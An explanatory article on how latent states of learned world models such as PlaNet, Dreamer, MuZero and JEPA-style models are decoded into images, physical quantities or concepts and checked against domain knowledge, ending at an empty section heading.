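# Decoding the latent states of learned world models to check their predictions

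## What is a latent world model, and what does it mean to decode one?

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to actions. The environment may be a robot arm and some blocks, a video game, or a Go board. Engineers build world models so that a program can try out an action in the model before taking it in the environment, or learn a whole behaviour inside the model.

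A latent world model predicts in an internal numerical code instead of in images or physical units. It represents the whole situation as a list of numbers, 32 in one early system and 1,536 in a recent one. The numbers get their meaning from training, not from a human designer, so even an expert on the environment cannot judge a prediction by looking at it. Decoding translates the code into something the expert can read.

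The term "world model" is loose. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer-reviewed, points out that computer-vision researchers often mean a video generator, while people who build language agents may mean a text simulation of a website. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) reserves "latent world model" for models that infer how an environment evolves under an agent's actions, and excludes video generators. The narrower sense is the useful one for decoding, since a video generator already produces something a person can watch.

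### From a camera frame to a predicted frame

The cart-pole is a standard test case in control. A cart slides along a rail, a pole swings freely from a hinge on the cart, and a motor pushes the cart left or right. In the swing-up version, the pole starts hanging down, and the controller has to swing it upright and keep it there.

Five numbers fix everything that happens next, given the pushes: the cart's position, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity. Together they make up the environment state, $s$. (The cosine and sine replace the angle itself because an angle jumps from 360 degrees back to zero.)

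*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, a system that had to solve this task without the five numbers, using only colour images of 64 by 64 pixels from a camera in front of the rail. Each image is an observation, $x$, made up of 12,288 numbers, but a single image still lacks some of the information in the original five. It shows where the pole is but not how fast it is swinging, and because the camera in this task does not move, the cart can roll out of view.

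An encoder, $h$, turns the frame into a latent state, $z$. It needs some memory of earlier frames and actions to infer the velocities. In PlaNet, the latent state consists of 200 numbers that carry memory forward and 30 that the model draws from a probability distribution. None of the 230 numbers has a label. If training has gone well, they encode the cart's position and the pole's swing, quite possibly with each spread over many numbers.

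Suppose the pole stands upright and the motor pushes the cart to the right. The push is the action, $a$. The latent dynamics, $f$, take the current latent state and the action and predict the next latent state, without using the camera. A decoder, $d$, can then turn the predicted latent state into a picture, which should show the cart slightly further to the right and the pole beginning to lean left.

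In symbols, with a hat for anything the model predicts, the world works like this:

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t), \qquad x_t = g(s_t)$$

and the model like this:

$$z_t = h(x_{\le t}, a_{<t}), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = d(\hat z_{t+1})$$

Here $F$ is the true dynamics, in this case the mechanics of carts and poles, and $g$ is the camera. The model has access to neither. It gets recorded frames and actions and has to make do with those. (Letters vary between papers. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, for instance, use $f$ for the true dynamics and put a hat on it for the learned version.)

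The step from $z_t$ to $\hat z_{t+1}$ is a one-step prediction. A rollout is a chain of these predictions, in which each predicted latent state is fed back into $f$ with the next push. Chu and colleagues treat one-step prediction and rollouts as different levels of capability, and reserve the higher level for models whose rollouts respect the laws of their domain. Hafner and colleagues remark that a perfect one-step model would also give perfect rollouts, but among models of limited capacity, the one that is best at single steps is generally not the one that is best at long rollouts. Small errors also accumulate over a rollout.

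The controller chooses each push by comparing many rollouts. At every decision, PlaNet's planner tries 1,000 candidate sequences of 12 pushes, keeps the 100 with the highest predicted reward, and draws 1,000 new candidates resembling those. It runs ten such rounds, which produce about 120,000 predicted latent states per decision. The planner predicts reward directly from these states, without using the decoder that Hafner and colleagues needed for training. Saving that computation is one of the main reasons to work in a latent space, but it also means that no one sees the predictions that steer the cart.

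Many latent dynamics models, including PlaNet, have a random component, so the same action from the same latent state can lead to different predictions. Decoding one rollout therefore shows only one sample of the model's possible predictions. Hafner and colleagues found that their PlaNet agent did not learn without the random component, perhaps because much of the state is hidden at the start of an episode. To get a single prediction from DreamerV3, which also has a random component, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider averaged 500 rollouts.

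### Three families, three training objectives

Whether a model comes with a decoder depends on what its designers trained it to predict.

The oldest of the three families learns by reconstructing observations, so its models have a decoder from the start, and the latent state must hold enough information for the decoder to redraw the frame. Ha and Schmidhuber popularized the modern version of the idea in *World Models* (2018), training their model in stages. They collected 10,000 random drives in a car-racing game, trained an encoder and decoder to compress each frame into 32 numbers and recover it, and then trained a second network to predict the next 32 numbers. PlaNet trains its encoder, dynamics, decoder and reward predictor jointly. Its successor Dreamer, introduced in *Dream to Control* (2019), learns its behaviour inside latent rollouts instead of searching for a plan at each step.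 DreamerV3 is a later version.

MuZero belongs to a second family, value-equivalent models. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how this DeepMind program learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without knowing their rules. Training unrolls the model for five steps and penalises only errors in the immediate reward, the value (roughly, how well the game will go from here) and the policy (which move to play). The latent state therefore does not have to contain enough information to redraw the board, or resemble the true state of the game in any way. TD-MPC2, a system for continuous control tasks such as the cart-pole, also learns from reward and value, but adds a term that pulls each predicted latent state towards the encoding of the observation that came next. Like MuZero, it has no decoder.

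The third family keeps that last term and drops the reward. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an idea of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, learns to predict the encoded next observation. On its own this objective has a trivial solution, because an encoder that maps every frame to the same vector makes prediction perfect and useless. DINO-WM escapes this collapse by taking a ready-made image encoder, DINOv2, and freezing it. LeWorldModel, the work of Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trains its own encoder and adds a penalty unless the latent states spread out like a round Gaussian cloud:

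$$\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{(departure from the Gaussian)}$$

This loss has no pixel term, and DINO-WM's method for avoiding collapse doesn't use reconstruction either, so a JEPA model works without a decoder.

To read a model from the second or third family, somebody has to supply a decoder. One way is to retrain the model with a decoder attached, as *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) did for MuZero on two board games and three Atari games. The errors of this co-trained decoder shape the latent states. Another way is to freeze the finished model and fit a post hoc decoder to it, as Maes and colleagues did with LeWorldModel. The choice affects what the decoded output is evidence of, because retraining with a decoder produces a somewhat different model from the one whose predictions were in question. A post hoc decoder leaves the model unchanged but can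 use only the information already in its latent states.

### Images, quantities, concepts

A latent state can be translated into three sorts of thing, and the cart-pole allows all of them.

An image is the most direct form of decoded output, with the decoder drawing the frame that the camera would have recorded. For a board game, the equivalent is the grid of pieces. Images let a person notice errors that nobody thought to look for, but they can leave important details unclear. When Maes and colleagues decoded rollouts of a simulated robot arm handling a cube, the images preserved the overall scene but did not fully preserve the angle of the arm's tip.

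Physical quantities can be read from latent states with a probe, a small model trained to predict one named quantity from frozen latent states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider fitted one probe to each of the five cart-pole numbers and then applied the probes to predicted latent states. The probe for the pole's angle produces a curve in degrees over 30 steps, which can be plotted alongside the actual angle. Probes can also recover velocities, which a single decoded frame cannot show. However, each probe predicts only the quantity it was trained to predict.

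Concepts and sentences are the loosest targets for decoding. The latent state is translated into a property, such as "the pole is past the point of recovery" or "Black's corner group is dead", or into a short description in words. Much of what experts know has this form. A Go player thinks more readily about live and dead groups than about the 81 or 361 points on a board, and a weather forecaster talks about fronts.

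Here, "decode" means to translate a latent state into human-readable form, whatever the target. Some writers call this "re-encoding", but that word could be confused with another operation used in this field, which is feeding a decoded image back to the encoder to get a new latent state, $h(d(z))$. The distance between $h(d(z))$ and the original $z$ is the round-trip residual, which is used to test the translation.

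### What counts as domain knowledge

Domain knowledge consists of the laws, rules, and constraints that people can state about an environment independently of the model, and that any real course of events would satisfy. Comparing a decoded prediction with a recording of what happened is a useful test, but only when a recording exists. PlaNet's planner considers 10,000 push sequences at one decision, and the cart then makes a single push, the average of the opening pushes in the best candidates from the last round. There is therefore no recording of the futures that the model predicted for the 10,000 sequences. Without a simulator to play the sequences out, those predictions can only be checked against general knowledge of how carts and poles behave.

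If probes have decoded a cart-pole rollout into positions, angles and velocities, we can use mechanics to check it without knowing where the cart actually went. At each step, the cart's position should change by about its velocity times the step length. The squares of the decoded cosine and sine of the pole's angle should add up to one. While the motor is off, mechanical energy may fall through friction but must not rise. In decoded images, the pole should keep its length when seen side-on.

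In a board game, the rules determine exactly what a move should do. After a move in Go, the decoded board should have one new stone of the right colour on a point that was empty, any captured stones should be gone, and every other point should be unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, used a game engine to compute the next position exactly from the rules. MuZero's search uses learned latent dynamics instead, so the same kind of engine can check its decoded predictions point by point.

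Physical checks are less exact for weather. The total mass of the atmosphere hardly changes from one day to the next, so a decoded forecast in which average surface pressure climbs steadily over the whole globe is wrong, even if every regional map looks reasonable. Decoded winds can be checked too, because away from the equator and well above the ground, large-scale winds blow nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure. Both rules are approximate, so someone has to choose a tolerance for each, and a forecast can pass both checks and still put a storm in the wrong place.

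Ha and Schmidhuber ran into a plain violation early on. In their second experiment the model simulated a room from the video game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them, and a controller learned to play entirely inside the model. In some rollouts it found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all. In others a fireball started to form and then went out as the player moved. The real game has no such rule. A prediction of this kind, which looks plausible but which the environment would not produce, is a hallucination. (Ha and Schmidhuber use the word more broadly, for everything the model generates.)

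When they turned the randomness of the model's predictions almost off, the model's monsters stopped shooting no matter what the player did, and the controller survived for an average of 2,086 time steps out of a possible 2,100. Because of this error, the same controller lasted only 193 steps in the actual game, about as long as one that pressed buttons at random.

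## Why can learned dynamics not be compared directly with what experts know?

The missing fireballs in Ha and Schmidhuber's model were easy to notice because the model had a decoder and a person could watch the screen. Comparing the latent dynamics $f$ directly with known equations, without decoding any images, would be quicker if it were possible. Anyone with the trained model can inspect $f$, and textbooks have the equations for carts, poles and pendulums.

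The textbook equations describe positions and velocities, while $f$ describes whatever numbers training produced. Recorded observations cannot determine which numbers those are.

To see why, take a trained model with encoder $h$, latent dynamics $f$ and decoder $d$, and pick any invertible function $\varphi$ on its latent states. It may rotate the latent space, stretch it or bend it, as long as another function can undo the change. Now build a second model:

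$$\tilde h = \varphi \circ h, \qquad \tilde f = \varphi \circ f \circ \varphi^{-1}, \qquad \tilde d = d \circ \varphi^{-1}$$

(The circle means that the function on the right acts first. Actions enter $f$ as before, so the formulas leave them out.) The new dynamics undo the rewriting, take the old step and rewrite the result. Over a rollout of $n$ steps, each $\varphi$ meets a $\varphi^{-1}$ and cancels:

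$$\tilde d \circ \tilde f^{\,n} \circ \tilde h = d \circ f^{\,n} \circ h$$

Both models therefore predict the same images for every sequence of actions, so no recording can provide evidence for one over the other. Their latent states and the formulas for their dynamics may still look unrelated.

JEPA models have no decoder, but the argument still applies. Huang (2026) proves in *SJEPA* that if a JEPA predicts the encoded next observation exactly, it still does so after any invertible transformation of the latent space. Nonzero errors can change in size. For example, shrinking every latent coordinate tenfold cuts the squared error a hundredfold, so raw latent errors are not comparable between models. LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty rules out this shrinking but not rotations. Rotating the latent space leaves both terms of the loss unchanged because it preserves the distances between latent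 states and the round shape of the Gaussian.

### A spring in other coordinates

A mass on a frictionless spring shows the problem in four numbers. Set the mass and the stiffness to 1, write $q$ for position and $v$ for velocity, and move time forward in steps of 0.1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} q \\ v \end{pmatrix}_{t+1} = A \begin{pmatrix} q \\ v \end{pmatrix}_{t}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ -0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

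An expert can read this matrix. The 0.1 adds the velocity times the time step to the position. The −0.1 is the spring pulling back in proportion to the displacement. The ones on the diagonal mean that neither quantity decays by itself, so there is no friction.

Suppose that a model has learned this system perfectly, but its two latent coordinates are $2q + v$ and $q + v$. The matrix $M$ makes the conversion, and the latent dynamics become $MAM^{-1}$:

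$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad MAM^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.5 \\ -0.2 & 1.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Someone who read this matrix in the same way would see heavy damping in the first coordinate, which loses 30% of its value at each step, and runaway growth in the second, although the spring has neither. The coordinates don't have sensible units either, since $2q + v$ adds metres to metres per second. Yet the predictions are right. If we pull the spring out to 1 and let go, $A$ takes $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -0.1)$. The latent version takes $(2, 1)$ to $(1.9, 0.9)$, which $M^{-1}$ converts back to $(1, -0.1)$.

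A model that learns from camera frames might instead store the current position and the next one. Its matrix would be $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1.01 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$, and neither stored coordinate would be velocity.

Even if the latent matrix matches $A$ exactly, the match does not show what each latent coordinate represents. For example, the latent matrix is also $A$ when the latent coordinates are $v$ and $-q$, in that order. An expert who inferred from the match that the first coordinate was the position would then be wrong.

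### What survives

All of these matrices have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal), 2, and the same determinant, 1.01. In two dimensions, the trace and determinant fix the eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix stretches and turns the space it acts on. Here the eigenvalues are $1 \pm 0.1i$, the solutions of $\lambda^2 - 2\lambda + 1.01 = 0$.

The angle of that pair is about 0.0997 radians per step, so a full swing takes 63 steps, or 6.30 time units, compared with $2\pi \approx 6.28$ for the real spring. The pair's magnitude is $\sqrt{1.01}$, about 1.005, so each step enlarges the swing by half a percent, and the swing doubles in about 139 steps. A frictionless spring's swing should stay the same size. The error comes from the crude time step, and an expert could find it in the scrambled matrix without decoding anything.

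Most learned dynamics are nonlinear, and these can be compared at fixed points, the states that $f$ maps to themselves. A smooth change of coordinates maps fixed points to fixed points and preserves their stability, meaning whether nearby states stay near or leave. It also preserves the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at a fixed point, where the Jacobian is the matrix that gives the effect of a small disturbance one step later. Away from fixed points, these eigenvalues generally change with the coordinates. A smooth change of coordinates also preserves the length of a repeating cycle, because if $n$ steps of $f$ return a state to where it started, $n$ steps of $\tilde f$ do the same for the corresponding state.

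With the motor off, a cart-pole can rest with the pole hanging or balanced upright, and any small disturbance to the upright pole should grow. If a latent model has no fixed point near the encoding of the upright pole, or if every small disturbance shrinks there, its dynamics are wrong in any coordinates. Huang recommends this kind of eigenvalue test but cautions that it describes the model only near the chosen point. If $f$ gives the next state, disturbances shrink when every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, whereas if the model gives a rate of change, every eigenvalue must have a negative real part.

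Names, units and individual terms of an equation do not survive, as one of Huang's experiments illustrates. The system was a frictionless pendulum, $\dot q = p$ and $\dot p = -\sin q$, which for small swings is the same as the spring. The model received 32 noisy numbers that mixed the angle $q$, the angular velocity $p$ and nonlinear functions of them, and compressed these to two. Huang first trained a JEPA purely for prediction, froze its coordinates and fitted an equation to them. In one training run the result had fourteen terms. Huang then let the search for a short equation influence the encoder as well, and the matching run produced:

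$$\dot z_1 = -0.806\, z_2, \qquad \dot z_2 = 0.822\, z_1 + 0.177 - 0.143\, z_1^2$$

Although this looks much like a pendulum, Huang's measurements count against reading $z_1$ as the angle and $z_2$ as the velocity with its sign reversed. An affine probe, which can only mix, scale and shift the latent coordinates, recovered the physical state with an average R² of 0.81 from the prediction-only coordinates but only 0.29 from the coordinates with the shorter laws. Huang also warns against comparing the two equations term by term, since they use different coordinates.

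Their periods can be compared, however, if both encoders are invertible, and the coefficients that Huang prints are enough to work them out. Near its resting point, the short law swings with a period of about 7.45 time units, and the long law with a period of about 4.60 and a slowly growing amplitude. The true value is 6.28. So the short law is about 19% too slow for small swings and the long law 27% too fast. (A real pendulum does take about 7.45 when it swings some 90 degrees to each side, so the short law may be a compromise between swings of different sizes.)

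### Can a better objective find the natural coordinates?

Researchers call a representation disentangled when it has one latent coordinate for each underlying factor, so that changing one factor changes one coordinate. The difficulty of getting such a representation through training is older than neural world models.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of observations. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a simple example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is positive and tails otherwise. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so $\mu$ cannot be worked out from the reports, however many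 there are.

One could also require the latent coordinates to be statistically independent. When the observations are linear mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian sources, this is enough to recover the sources up to order and scale, using a method called independent component analysis. It fails for nonlinear mixtures, for a reason Georges Darmois gave in 1952. For example, we can turn people's height and weight into independent coordinates by keeping height and replacing weight with each person's weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two coordinates together still determine height and weight. But we could also get independent coordinates by starting with weight and using the height percentile, or by starting with almost any smooth combination of the two, so independence is not enough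 to single out one set of coordinates.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into a theorem about disentanglement. For any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one at almost every point. So for any perfectly disentangled model of the data, another model produces the same observations with latent variables that are completely entangled with those of the first. The observations alone cannot determine which model is true.

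The theorem is about arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. But when they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images with known factors such as shape and position, random seeds and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

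Unlike those image collections, the data used to train world models are ordered in time. Darmois's construction assumes unrelated samples, and Hyvärinen and colleagues review conditions under which temporal structure makes the sources recoverable. Even then, the sources can be recovered only up to their order, their signs and a monotonic rescaling of each, so their units remain unknown. González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, find a similar limit for a training method that contrasts each true next observation with wrong ones. With unlimited data, perfect optimisation and Gaussian noise in the dynamics, their method recovers a linear system's matrix $A$ only as $LAL^{-1}$, where $L$ is an unknown invertible matrix. The spring example has this form, with $M$ in place of $L$.

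Equivalent coordinates can differ a good deal in how easy they are to learn. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave LeWorldModel the five cart-pole numbers after passing them through up to three layers of invertible scrambling. The controller solved the task with no layers or one, but failed with two or more, although the input always contained the same information. The choice of coordinates therefore affects training, but coordinates that are easy to learn need not be ones an expert would recognise.

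### When the latent state is not a rewritten environment state

So far, the latent state has been a reversible rewriting of the environment state. Real latent states are often less tidy. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, state what a comparison with physics needs: a map $\nu$ from latent states to physical quantities, such that predicting and then translating gives the same result as translating and then applying the true dynamics:

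$$\nu(f(z)) = F(\nu(z))$$

Three properties of trained models make $\nu$ hard to find, or leave nothing for it to find.

Peper and colleagues argue that latent states are hard to interpret mainly because their representations are distributed. Neural networks tend to encode each feature partly in many latent variables, so the pole's angle need not correspond to any one of PlaNet's 230 coordinates. The extra dimensions also weaken the eigenvalue test. At a fixed point, a faithful model has the real system's eigenvalues, but someone has to separate them from many others that describe how the model responds to latent states no observation would produce.

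Another difficulty is that a latent state often summarises a history, which it must do to hold velocities. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cut TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel from three frames to one, the error in decoded velocities rose from about 10% to about 130% of the error obtained with shuffled targets. In a recurrent model like PlaNet, two histories that end in the same physical state can produce different latent states. The latent state can also change while the cart stands still, because another frame has reduced the uncertainty about where things are.

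A latent state of this kind is closer to a belief than to a physical state, and beliefs don't obey the equations that physical states do. Suppose the pole may have fallen 60 degrees to the left or 60 degrees to the right, with equal probability. The average cosine is 0.5 and the average sine is 0, so the averaged tip is only half a pole's length from the hinge. No real pole can have its tip there, although this is the correct average of two possible positions.

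Finally, a training objective may let the model drop information, and then no $\nu$ can recover the full state. Value-equivalent models such as MuZero are the main case. A model of the spring trained only to predict a reward equal to $q^2 + v^2$ needs just one latent number, because each step of $A$ multiplies this quantity by exactly 1.01. With only that number, the model would predict every reward perfectly, but an expert would find no oscillation in its dynamics, which would have a single eigenvalue, 1.01.

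In the extreme case, the latent states collapse. Huang removed the terms that keep them spread out and trained the pendulum model only on one-step prediction with a preference for short equations. In all three runs the learned law was $\dot z_1 = 0$, $\dot z_2 = 0$, so the latent state never changes. The encoder had squeezed all observations into a region about eighty times narrower than before, and the latent prediction error was over a thousand times smaller than that of the model whose law did produce a swinging motion.

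## How is a latent state turned back into an image?

A decoder avoids the problem of unknown coordinates because it converts latent states into pixels whatever the coordinates are. But a decoder is itself a trained network and makes its own errors. The images it produces depend on which mistakes its training penalised and on whether it was trained together with the world model or afterwards.

### Training the decoder with the model

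PlaNet and Dreamer produce two probability distributions for the random part of the latent state. One, $p_t$, depends only on the part that carries memory forward, so it is a prediction made before the new frame arrives. The other, $q_t$, depends on the encoded frame as well. In simplified form, and without the term for reward, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \lVert d(z_t) - x_t \rVert^2 + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}[q_t \,\Vert\, p_t]$$

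where the random part of $z_t$ is a sample from $q_t$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the terms.

The first term is the reconstruction error. *MuDreamer* (2024) points out that it forces all information about the observation through the model's hidden state. But the error weights every pixel equally, so a large moving background adds more to it than a small ball, even if the ball decides the game.

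The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the frame shifted the model's prediction:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\Vert\, p] = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose a door is either open or closed, and the memory assigns each a probability of one half. If the frame shows with certainty which it is, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the memory had already assigned a probability of 90% to the door's actual position, the divergence would be only 0.11 nats.

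Training can reduce this term by improving the predictions or by making the encoder leave out whatever is hard to predict, such as the flicker of leaves behind the door. The reconstruction term penalises such omissions. The latent state is therefore a compromise between the two terms, and it favours details that are both visible and predictable.

The KL term also matters for decoding rollouts. During training, the decoder receives latent states drawn from $q_t$, but a rollout has no input frames, so its latent states come from $p_t$. Training prepares the decoder for these states only to the extent that $p_t$ resembles $q_t$, and the KL term pulls the two distributions together.

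### From DreamerV2 to Dreamer 4

DreamerV2 replaced the random part's Gaussian numbers with categorical variables, each of which picks one option from a fixed list. It also introduced KL balancing, which gives separate weights to improving the prediction and to simplifying the encoding. DreamerV3, which *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced and *Nature* published in 2025, keeps both changes. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) writes out its two KL losses:

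$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q_t) \,\Vert\, p_t]), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max(1, \mathrm{KL}[q_t \,\Vert\, \mathrm{sg}(p_t)])$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ stops gradients, so training treats its contents as a constant. The first loss therefore trains only the prediction, and the second only restrains the encoding. Because of the floor of 1, a divergence below one nat produces no gradient. According to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), the floor applies to the sum over all the categorical variables, so they share one nat per frame. An unexpected door adds 0.69 nats, so if nothing else in the frame is surprising, the loss does not push the encoder to drop the door.

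Earlier models needed a different weight on the second loss depending on how complex the images were. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that combining the floor with a small fixed weight removed that need. When observations are lists of measurements, DreamerV3 also compresses them with $\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$ so that large values don't dominate the loss. Comparing the decoded measurements with a physical law requires undoing this compression first.

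Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), uses two networks. A tokenizer with 400 million parameters compresses each frame into tokens and reconstructs the frame from them. A dynamics model with 1.6 billion parameters predicts the tokens, 256 for each Minecraft frame.

The tokenizer is trained separately from the dynamics model and supplies the decoder. As in Ha and Schmidhuber's staged training, reconstruction error affects how the tokenizer encodes each frame but not how the dynamics model learns from those encodings. This makes errors easier to trace, because running recorded frames through the tokenizer alone shows what it loses.

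### Fitting a decoder to a finished model

*MuDreamer* and *Dreamer-CDP* both describe variants of Dreamer that drop reconstruction altogether. Their latent states, like those of JEPA models, need a post hoc decoder. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and the latent dynamics, so that nothing in the later steps can change them.
2. Run recorded frames through the encoder and store each latent state with its frame.
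3. Train a decoder to turn each latent state back into its frame, for example by minimising $\lVert d(h(x)) - x \rVert^2$ with $h$ fixed.
4. Test it on encoded frames from episodes that the decoder's training did not include.
5. Only then run the latent dynamics and decode the predicted latent states.

Training the decoder on the predicted latent states we want to read, paired with the true future frames, would teach it to correct the model's mistakes. If the model always predicted the cart 5 cm too far to the left, the decoder would learn to draw it 5 cm to the right of the predicted position, and the decoded video would not show the error.

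*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a decoder of this kind only for visualization. Its frozen encoder divides a frame into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, so the latent state holds about 75,000 numbers and preserves the layout of the scene. The decoder's layers enlarge this grid step by step into an image, and the decoder is trained with squared error.

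LeWorldModel's latent state has only 192 numbers and no grid, so its decoder has to determine the position of everything in the image. Maes and colleagues gave the decoder 196 learned queries, one for each patch of the output image. Each query extracts the information for its patch from the latent state. They also decoded latent states at several points during LeWorldModel's training. The early images showed mainly slowly changing features, and more of the scene could be recovered later.

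Zhou and colleagues also scored their decoded predictions with LPIPS, which compares two images by the responses of a trained vision network. Lower scores mean greater similarity. On PushT, a task in which a round pusher must move a T-shaped block into a target position, DINO-WM scored 0.007, compared with 0.039 for a version that kept only one summary vector per frame from the same encoder.

The LPIPS score also improved with more training data, from 0.056 with 200 recordings to 0.005 with 18,500, while the success rate in planning rose from 8% to 92%. So decoded images seem to reflect the quality of the model. But the score combines the errors of the decoder and the dynamics, so a decoder trained on more recordings would improve it even if the dynamics stayed the same.

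### One ball or two?

When the latent state doesn't determine some detail of the image, how the decoder draws that detail depends on its training objective. For example, suppose a frame is black except for one white ball covering $n$ pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1. The latent state records that there is a ball but not which side it is on. In half of the training frames with this latent state, the ball was on the left, and in the other half it was on the right.

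If the decoder gives a pixel in the left-hand position brightness $c$, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2$$

which is smallest at $c = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The same holds on the right, so a squared-error decoder draws two half-bright balls. Their average total error is $n/2$. One sharp ball would have no error half the time and an error of $2n$ the other half, when one ball is missing and another is in the wrong place. That averages $n$, which is no better than leaving the ball out. If the ball were on the left 90% of the time, the best brightnesses would be 0.9 and 0.1. In general, the best output under squared error is the average of all the frames that share a latent state.

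A generative decoder learns to produce frames that could have come from the recordings. No recording contains two half-bright balls, so the decoder draws one sharp ball, which is on the left in about half of its samples. Someone who sees a single sample would think the model had predicted the ball's position. To find the uncertainty, they would have to decode the same latent state many times and count how often the ball is on the left.

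When a squared-error decoder produces a sharp ball, the model may still have predicted several outcomes. In a model such as DreamerV3, sampling the random part of the latent state may select one of them before decoding.

Blur in an image from a decoder trained with squared error may therefore mean that the latent state is missing information, but another common cause is a decoder that has not learned to extract information the state contains.

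### Testing the decoder first

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) tested for this second cause. LePlanner is a controller that revises a plan several times inside a frozen LeWorldModel, trying to bring the predicted latent state close to the encoding of a goal image. It optimises only distances between lists of 192 numbers, so Bansal and colleagues trained two post hoc decoders to see what the plans looked like, one for PushT and one for TwoRooms, where a dot has to pass through a doorway in the wall between two rooms.

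The usual measure of such a decoder is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, and MSE is the mean squared error over all pixels. Each additional 10 dB means the squared error is ten times smaller. The TwoRooms decoder reached 54.8 dB on held-out episodes, which means a typical error of less than half a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Rounding a perfect image to whole steps on that scale would give about 59 dB.

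Bansal and colleagues also compared each decoder with a baseline that always outputs the average training image. The table's last column can be calculated from the decoder's MSE if pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Test | Decoder's MSE | Average image's MSE | Improvement | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms, held-out episodes | 0.00000597 | 0.00193 | 324 times | 52.2 dB |
| PushT, held-out frames from the stored set | 0.000678 | 0.00482 | 7.1 times | 31.7 dB |
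| PushT, 256 fresh frames | 0.00128 | 0.00473 | 3.7 times | 28.9 dB |

The PSNR of 52.2 dB for TwoRooms is lower than the 54.8 dB that Bansal and colleagues report. The gap may arise because averaging the PSNR of individual frames gives a higher figure than computing PSNR from the average error. At either value, the decoder reconstructs images almost exactly.

The baseline matters because PSNR depends heavily on how much of the picture changes. In TwoRooms, the average image alone would score about 27 dB, although it cannot show where the dot is. The PushT decoder scores only slightly higher, at 29 dB, but its images show where the block and the pusher are.

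The choice of test frames also matters. In the two PushT rows, the decoder looked almost twice as good when the data was split by frame as it did on fresh frames, probably because nearly identical neighbouring frames from the same episode ended up on both sides of the split.

Based on these results, Bansal and colleagues treat the TwoRooms images as evidence about the world model. They use the PushT images only to judge the position and rough shape of objects, and do not count blur as evidence about the model. They make no claims from decoded images for Reacher and the cube task, where they trained no decoder.

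For each rollout, they then lined up the actual frames in the top row, the same frames after encoding and decoding in the middle row, and the decoded predictions in the bottom row. The middle row contains no predictions, so the dynamics cannot cause differences between it and the top row. Differences between the middle and bottom rows point to the dynamics.

In TwoRooms, the middle row matched the top row throughout. The decoded prediction was accurate for the first block of actions, with a latent error of 0.101, but the error was at least 1.85 from the second block on. The predicted dot got stuck at the wall while the real one went through the doorway. Bansal and colleagues explain this as a smooth predictor crossing a wall it shouldn't cross, which is the opposite of what they describe in the images. The last four action blocks were incomplete and padded, so their errors are not directly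 comparable with the first block's, and the padding may have caused some of the failure.

In PushT, the error grew gradually from 0.009 to 0.074 over five blocks. The middle row was blurrier than the top one, so the blur in the bottom row is not evidence of bad dynamics.

The comparison is incomplete because the middle row tests the decoder only on latent states that came from real frames. A predicted latent state may be unlike any of those, and the decoder may draw a plausible but wrong image, or one with errors that the dynamics did not predict. The round-trip residual is one way to look for this.

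### What the two kinds of decoder are evidence of

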